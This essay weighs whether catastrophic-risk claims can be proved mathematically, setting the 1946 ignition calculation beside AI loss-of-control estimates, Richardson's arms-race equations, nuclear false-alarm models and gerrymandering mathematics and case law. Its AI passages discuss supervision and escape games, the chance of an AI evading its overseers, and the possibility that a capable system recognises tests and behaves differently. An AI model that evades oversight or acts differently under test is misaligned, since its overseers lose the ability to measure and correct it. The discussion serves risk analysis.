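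In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had decided to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. The story is popular, but Bethe rejected it. According to Nautilus, he said that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but "simply impossible."

People affected one quantity in the argument, the size of the bomb, but the conclusion didn't depend on their choice. According to the report's abstract, most of which is reproduced in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, a further loss of energy would prevent ignition even for a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Physicists could leave people out of the argument because nothing people might realistically do would change the answer. This is rarely true of growth models of AI research. In Solomonoff's equations, for instance,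 the answer depends on how much people spend.

### A comparable number for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to do a similar calculation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. The paper calls the wartime story apocryphal and gives Compton's figure as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark calculated a 90 per cent probability for AI, and that he thinks it is not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it".

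Other estimates vary widely. Engels and colleagues cite 10 to 20 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a negligible figure from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes such figures as best guesses that no scientific method can currently replace. People also mean different things by AI "doom", such as human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society, whereas it was clear in 1946 what the atmosphere catching fire meant.

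A calculation like the one from 1946 would need a quantity in place of the fusion rate. Engels and colleagues propose the success rate of weaker AI systems at supervising stronger ones, which they estimate from games. They predict that, with a gap of 400 Elo points between the two systems, supervision would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate game and 9.4 per cent in a simulated escape attempt. They acknowledge that the games are simple and that the deceptive systems deceive only because they are instructed to.

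More realistic games would help, but they would not produce an upper limit like the one the physicists had on the fusion rate. The equivalent for AI would be an upper limit on the chance that a system of a given capability evades its supervisors, whatever it tries, and I know of no such limit. Nitrogen fuses at the same rate in an accelerator as in the air if the energy is the same, but a capable AI system may recognise a test and behave differently in it, so tests can't easily establish a limit.

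Engels and colleagues also note that the risk depends on how often people take it. Suppose companies put a new superintelligent system under such supervision at intervals of τ years, and each attempt has a probability p of permanent loss of control. The chance that people are still in control after t years is:

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

If p is 10 per cent and there is one attempt a year, the chance falls to one half after about 6.6 years. With one attempt every two years, it takes about 13 years. Policy can change τ, so even a reliable value of p would not be enough to calculate the danger.

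### Arms races, deterrence and false alarms

In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was no chance of the planned hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, and that its danger lay in human behaviour and not in its physical nature. Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, used physics to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the air, but physics cannot predict how many bombs governments will explode.

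There is mathematics for that question too, and its variables describe people. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who had served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote a pair of equations for an arms race between two countries:

dx/dt = f₁y − a₁x + g₁

dy/dt = f₂x − a₂y + g₂

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament. For each country, f measures how strongly it reacts to the other's arms, a measures how strongly the expense restrains it, and g represents its standing grievances. The race settles down if a₁a₂ is greater than f₁f₂, meaning that the restraint from expense is stronger than the countries' reactions to each other's arms.

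Suppose both countries have a = 0.2 and g = 1 per year. If f is 0.1, their armaments level off at 10 units each. If f is 0.3, they keep growing and eventually double about every seven years.

An arms race therefore has its own multiplication factor. One extra unit of arms in the second country leads the first to add f₁/a₁ units in the long run, and each of these leads the second to add f₂/a₂. The factor is the product of the two, f₁f₂/(a₁a₂), and the race runs away if it exceeds 1. In the example, it is 0.25 with the weaker reaction and 2.25 with the stronger.

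An arms race has the same threshold as a chain reaction, but a treaty or a new government can change the arms race's factor. Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, although the physics of fission has not changed.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling analysed how fear of a surprise attack can itself cause an attack. For example, suppose a country loses 100 if it waits and the other side strikes, 60 if it strikes first, and nothing if neither strikes. It does better to strike first if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 60 per cent. If the other country faces the same losses, both can stay at peace indefinitely, or both can attack because each expects the other to.

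Now suppose both countries move their missiles to submarines, which a surprise attack can't easily destroy. Striking first no longer prevents much of the retaliation, so a country's loss from striking first rises to, say, 90. It then gains from striking first only if it thinks an attack is more than 90 per cent likely. The danger has fallen although both sides have the same warheads as before, so a physicist couldn't detect the change by examining the warheads alone.

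War could also start by mistake. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models the risk that American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack. The model combines a fault tree, which breaks an accident into the events that must occur together to cause it, with a Poisson process, which describes events that occur at random at some average rate. Its inputs include the probability of a crisis between the two countries, the rate of false alarms and the probabilities of leaders' decisions.

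A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose there are two serious false alarms a year, the countries are in crisis 1 per cent of the time, and leaders would launch missiles in response to 5 per cent of false alarms during a crisis. If they never launch outside a crisis, the expected rate of accidental war is 2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.001 a year. The chance of an accidental war over fifty years is then about 5 per cent. Halving any of the three numbers roughly halves the risk.

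The study found two ways to reduce the risk, according to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Leaders could have more time to find out whether an alarm is real, or countries could lower their alert level for part of the time. The institute recommends first checking how these measures would affect other risks, including deliberate war.

Such a model makes disagreements easier to locate, but it doesn't make the inputs reliable. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge in a supplement that little public data exists on how often alarms have led to emergency conferences. RAND later published simple fault trees that also covered the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia, which could lead to nuclear war without a false alarm. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) considers both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain. Even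 the consequences depend on human choices, such as which targets to attack, because an attack on many cities could cause a nuclear winter.

### Is a singularity claim about the runaway or the danger?

The nuclear chain reaction shows that a runaway process can be defined without describing the people around it. The definition needs a definable quantity and a law for how it grows, and the law for fission doesn't mention people. For AI research, a reasonable candidate for the quantity is the number of copies of a fixed system that the chips can run, but there is no growth law as reliable as the one for fission. Fission also ran without people in the natural reactor at Oklo, while nobody has observed AI systems improving AI unattended.

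Critics of closed models can point out that nobody derives the risk of nuclear war from M. If the claim is that AI will end human control or bring a break in human history, it belongs with the models of Richardson, Schelling and Barrett. A closed theorem could establish such a claim only if its conclusion, like the ignition result, held no matter what any government, company or rival did.

A singularity claim can be about runaway growth, as in predictions of a finite-time singularity. It can also be about people, as in predictions of a technological singularity, even if machines cause the change. Thorstad's three-part analysis combines the two, so a growth theorem can prove at most part of the claim he analyzes.

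Runaway and danger can also occur separately. A reactor has M above 1 whenever its operators raise its power, usually without harm. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* gives an example of danger without a singularity, in which AI systems divide their labour between raising capability, A, and improving oversight, S, the ability to monitor and control AI. As A rises, the share of labour left for capability falls as 1/√A, just fast enough to prevent a singularity. A then grows exponentially, but S grows only about as fast as the square root of A. If both start at 1, S is about 140 when A reaches 10,000, even though 99 per cent of the labour by then goes into oversight.

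The example assumes that doubling the research labour quadruples its output (λ = 2), which is more than economists usually allow. But λ = 1 with β = 0.5 produces the same curves, so the result doesn't depend on that assumption. How quickly oversight research gets harder does matter, and the paper suggests measuring it. The paper also warns that its theorems can't justify treating S/A as a measure of adequate oversight, which is an assumption about the world. If the assumption holds, a government could see S/A fall for years without any sign of a singularity.

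## The comparison with gerrymandering

Gerrymandering is a good test of the view that a claim about people can't be stated mathematically, because it requires voters, unlike a chain reaction, which can run in a rock with nobody near it. Map-makers favour a party by packing its opponents into a few districts that the opponents win by huge margins, or by cracking them, spreading them over many districts that the opponents narrowly lose. Mathematicians have produced exact measures of gerrymandering, algorithms for detecting it and an impossibility theorem about it.

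### Counting wasted votes

In 2015 Nicholas Stephanopoulos, a law professor, and Eric McGhee, a political scientist, proposed a score called the efficiency gap. A vote counts as wasted if it goes to a loser, or if it goes to a winner who already has the half of the votes needed to win. Bernstein and Duchin (2017), in *A formula goes to court*, write the score as:

EG = (votes wasted by A − votes wasted by B) / all votes

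A positive score means the map disadvantages party A. Suppose five districts have 100 voters each. A wins three of them 55–45 and loses the other two 30–70.

| Districts | Wasted by A | Wasted by B |
|---|---|---|
| Three that A wins 55–45 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 3 × 45 = 135 |
| Two that A loses 30–70 | 2 × 30 = 60 | 2 × 20 = 40 |
| Total | 75 | 175 |

The gap is (75 − 175)/500, or 20 per cent in A's favour. A won three of the five seats with 45 per cent of the votes.

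If six voters in each district now switch from A to B, A loses the first three districts by 49–51 and the other two by 24–76. A wastes all 195 of its votes and B wastes 55, so the same map scores 28 per cent against A. The score depends on both the district lines and the votes, so it can't be calculated from the lines alone.

*Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (2020) lists these jumps as a weakness of the efficiency gap. Stephanopoulos and McGhee had allowed for them by requiring anyone who challenges a map to show that the disadvantage would persist after a modest swing in the vote.

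### The standard of fairness inside the formula

If turnout is the same in every district, the formula simplifies to:

EG = A's lead in votes − half of A's lead in seats

In the first example, A trails by 10 per cent of the votes and leads by 20 per cent of the seats, which again gives −20 per cent. The score is zero when a party's lead in seats is twice its lead in votes. By this standard, a party with 60 per cent of the votes should have 70 per cent of the seats. If it has only 60 per cent of the seats, the map scores 10 per cent against it, although many people would call that result perfectly fair. Stephanopoulos and McGhee suggested 8 per cent as the threshold for an unacceptable map.

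They defended the doubling as a reasonable bonus for the larger party. Bernstein and Duchin accept that real elections often produce such a bonus, but they have seen no persuasive argument that elections should, and they consider this the most serious flaw in the formula. In *Measuring Political Gerrymandering*, Tapp (2018) concludes that one of the other versions of the formula is preferable to the original. The algebra is valid for every version, so it can't determine which one measures fairness.

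A threshold can also be so low that every possible map exceeds it. If two parties split the vote evenly in a state with five districts, one of them must win at least three seats, and the efficiency gap is then at least 10 per cent. Stephanopoulos and McGhee limited their historical analysis to elections with eight or more seats.

### Comparing a map with its alternatives

Another method does not assume an ideal ratio of seats to votes. Researchers generate thousands of maps that obey the state's rules, apply the same votes to each and check whether the real map is unusual. Bernstein and Duchin give a hypothetical case in which a party's share of seats is 1.25 times its share of votes, while the ratio lies between 1.05 and 1.15 in 95 per cent of the generated maps. That would be excellent evidence that the real map is skewed.

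Nobody can check every alternative. In Minnesota, each state senate district consists of two state house districts. Even if the house districts stay as they are, there are more than 6 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair them up. DeFord, Duchin and Solomon (2019), in *Recombination*, therefore designed a way to sample maps at random, which they call ReCom:

1. Start with any valid map made of small units, such as precincts, the smallest areas for which officials report votes.
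2. Merge two neighbouring districts.
3. Connect the units in the merged area by a random tree, a network with exactly one route between any two units.
4. Cut a link that leaves two parts with nearly equal populations. These are the new districts. If there is no such link, draw another tree.
5. Repeat this tens of thousands of times and keep the maps.

One test of ReCom used a square grid of 10,000 units divided into ten districts. One party had 40 per cent of the votes, first in a block along the top of the grid and then in a block along the left side. The two cases are the same apart from a quarter turn, so a good sample should give the same answer for both. An older method moves one unit at a time between districts. After a million steps, it mostly gave the party four seats in one case and none in the other, because it had hardly moved from its starting map. ReCom gave three to five seats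 in both cases after 10,000 steps.

ReCom does not give every lawful map the same chance. In one example, a tidy division of a grid was more than 10⁹⁰⁰ times as likely as a snaky one. DeFord and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since districting rules usually favour tidy shapes and almost all possible maps are snaky. But it means a map is "typical" only relative to a distribution that somebody chose. They also write that legal rules on districting are never precise enough to have a single mathematical reading. For example, most states ask for compact districts, but very few try to define "compact".

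Choosing how to interpret the rules resembles choosing a reference machine for universal intelligence, but it is less of a problem because researchers can repeat the analysis under several reasonable interpretations. If a map is extreme under all of them, the choice hardly matters.

### A third of the vote and no seats

Republicans often win between 30 and 40 per cent of the vote in statewide elections in Massachusetts, yet by 2018 they had not won a US House seat there since 1994. In *Locating the representational baseline*, Duchin, Gladkova and colleagues (2018) tested whether gerrymandering, the obvious explanation, was the cause. They used the results of 13 elections for president and US senator instead of House elections, because so many House seats had no Republican candidate, including five of the nine in 2016.

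"Locating the Representational Baseline: Republicans in Massachusetts" tests whether any group of towns or precincts with enough people for a district had a Republican majority, even if the group was scattered across the state. It ranks the towns or precincts by Republican margin per resident and adds them one at a time, starting with the most Republican, until the majority disappears. It proves that no group with more residents than the one at that point can have a Republican majority.

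In five of the 13 elections, no such group was large enough for even one district. George W. Bush won 35.2 per cent of the two-party vote in 2000, but he carried only 31 of the 351 towns. The largest group of towns with a Bush majority had 426,304 people, and a district needed about 705,000, so no district made of whole towns could have had a Bush majority.

The reason was that Republican voters were spread too evenly. In 2016 Donald Trump won 35.3 per cent, almost the same share as Bush, but his support varied more from town to town. That year, enough towns were strongly Republican to make up two districts, if one ignores where they lie. Simulations in *Asymmetry in Political Geography and Compactness in Districting* (2021) give Massachusetts Republicans 1.8 House seats on average. Duchin and colleagues reached a different finding, but their proof covers only five elections, and they too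 found that Republicans could win seats with the votes from other years.

The efficiency gap works poorly in Massachusetts. In a partly different set of five elections, every possible map of nine districts has a gap of at least 11 per cent, so all of them fail the 8 per cent test. In the 2002 Senate election, no Republican stood against the Democrat John Kerry, and Duchin and colleagues count the votes for his Libertarian opponent as Republican. The Libertarian's 18.7 per cent of the vote could not have won him a single district. Yet with equal turnout across districts, the formula gives a gap of 12.6 per cent against the Democrats when they win all nine, because they wasted more votes.

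### Three demands that can conflict

The mathematicians Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon proved that the trouble is not peculiar to Massachusetts. Alexeev and Mixon (2017), in *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering*, consider three demands on a map:

- The districts have roughly equal numbers of voters.
- No district has too contorted a shape. The test is 4π times the area divided by the square of the perimeter, which is 1 for a circle, about 0.79 for a square and close to 0 for a long, winding shape.
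- When the parties are nearly tied, the efficiency gap stays at least some fixed amount below its maximum of 50 per cent.

For any number of districts and any fixed tolerances, however generous, there is some arrangement of voters for which no map meets all three requirements.

The proof relies on mixing the voters very finely, as in a state divided into tiny squares that each have slightly more A voters than B voters. A district with a simple shape consists almost entirely of whole squares, so A wins it. B can win a district only if the boundary winds through many squares to pick out B voters, and such a boundary is too long to pass the shape test. A therefore wins every district narrowly, B wastes all its votes, and the gap approaches 50 per cent.

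In Alexeev and Mixon's illustration, each square has five A voters and four B voters. An algorithm that ignores how people vote draws five tidy districts, and B wins none of them despite getting 44 per cent of the vote. The gap is over 38 per cent. Alexeev and Mixon then drew districts by hand that cut the gap to about 2 per cent, but the worst shape score fell from over 0.70 to about 0.12. One proposal treats any score below 0.20 as suspicious.

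Alexeev and Mixon concede that voters this evenly mixed may be unlikely in practice. If all of A's voters lived in the west and all of B's in the east, fair and tidy districts would be easy to draw. *Compact majority-minority districts almost never exist* (2024) extends the result to voters placed at random, and reports that the result depends little on the exact probabilities. How close a real state comes to such a mixture is an empirical question about where people live.

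### What the courts made of it

The efficiency gap reached the US Supreme Court in *Gill v. Whitford* (2018), a case from Wisconsin. According to the ruling, Republicans won 60 of the 99 seats in the state assembly in 2012 with 48.6 per cent of the two-party vote, and 63 seats in 2014 with 52 per cent. The simplified formula gives a gap of about 13 per cent for 2012 and 10 per cent for 2014. A lower federal court had struck down the map in 2016, using the gap as supporting evidence alongside evidence that the legislators had intended to entrench their party.

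The Supreme Court set that judgment aside without deciding whether federal courts could hear such claims. It held that voters must show harm in their own districts. William Whitford, the lead plaintiff, lived in a Madison district where Democrats had 81.9 per cent of the vote under the real map and would have had 82 per cent under the one his side preferred. In a passage that the law blogger Althouse (2018) quotes, the Court objected that a statewide score treats him the same as a voter whose district the map-makers had changed. It described the case as one about "group political interests, not individual legal rights", so even a correctly calculated score could measure something other than what the law protects.

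The Court went further a year later in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, which concerned a Republican map in North Carolina and a Democratic one in Maryland. It ruled five to four that federal courts can't review partisan gerrymandering. According to the National Constitution Center's *Roberts and Kagan have different visions of how democracy should work*, the majority found no standard judges could use to measure how extreme a gerrymander was. The majority accepted that excessive partisanship may be incompatible with democratic principles, but left the remedy to legislatures and the states.

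Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the practices at issue "imperil our system of government". She proposed using the state's own districting criteria, without the partisan aim, as a baseline, so that judges would not have to invent an ideal of fairness. One expert had generated 3,000 maps of North Carolina this way, and every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real map. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019), the majority answered that this still leaves open how much partisanship is too much.

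The majority was right that a collection of random maps doesn't contain a cut-off. Whether judges may choose one is a legal question, on which the dissent seems to have the better argument. Since the 1960s the Court has required districts to have roughly equal populations, although no theorem determines how much inequality to tolerate.

*Rucho* was still the law in late 2026. Texas Republicans had redrawn their map to gain up to five House seats, and California Democrats had responded with a map meant to gain five. KIOS's *The Supreme Court lets California use its new, Democratic-friendly congressional map* (2026) reports that the Court allowed both. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the impetus for each was "partisan advantage pure and simple". That description helps a map's defenders in federal court, because a map drawn mainly on the basis of race is illegal. Even if two maps and their votes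 are identical, one map can therefore be legal and the other illegal, depending on why legislators drew them.

The rules on race have changed as well. The Week's *GOP notches more victories in redistricting fight* reports that in *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, the Supreme Court found that creating majority-Black districts was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. Researchers who generate random maps have often required each one to have at least as many districts with a large minority population as the existing map. They may now have to drop that requirement, which would change what counts as a typical map even if voters live in the same places.

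Partisan maps can still fail for other reasons. Virginia's highest court threw out a Democratic map, four to three, because legislators had broken the state's procedure for adopting it. In September the US Supreme Court confirmed that Missouri could not use its new map in the midterm elections (Rice, 2026, *In a win for voters, Supreme Court blocks Missouri's gerrymandered map*).

### How far the likeness to AI goes

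Gerrymandering is a counterexample to the strongest claim of those who oppose mathematical statements of an intelligence explosion, which is that any claim involving people must be vague. The statement that no group of towns could have given Bush a district in 2000 is as definite as a statement about neutrons, and it has a proof. If someone specified how researchers, companies and governments behave, a claim about AI and its effects on people could be just as exact.

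But the votes and the standard of fairness came from outside the mathematics. A claim that AI will bring a break in human history similarly needs data on what people do and a decision about how large a change counts as a break. That decision is much like the question that divided the justices in *Rucho*.

The first problem with the comparison is the data. Officials count votes in whole numbers, and two honest counts of the same ballots should agree. Capability has no comparable unit, and researchers still dispute how to measure it. A researcher can also apply votes from past elections to 10,000 maps, but nobody has a record of how voters, companies or governments responded to AI systems that don't exist yet. One could simulate 10,000 futures, but the responses would come from the modeller's assumptions.

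Even for elections, the method works only if votes stay the same when the district lines change. It can't predict how politicians will react to a ruling. Stephanopoulos told Newsmax in *How the Supreme Court Fueled a Gerrymandering Arms Race* (2026) that *Rucho* had "absolutely paved the way" for the wave of new maps. No analysis of earlier votes could have shown that Texas would redraw its districts mid-decade or that California would respond.

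The Massachusetts proof avoids this problem because it covers everything a map-maker could do with whole towns. There are finitely many groups of towns, and one inequality rules out all the large ones. A proof that people will lose control of AI would, like the ignition result, have to hold whatever people did, and nobody has a complete list of their possible responses.
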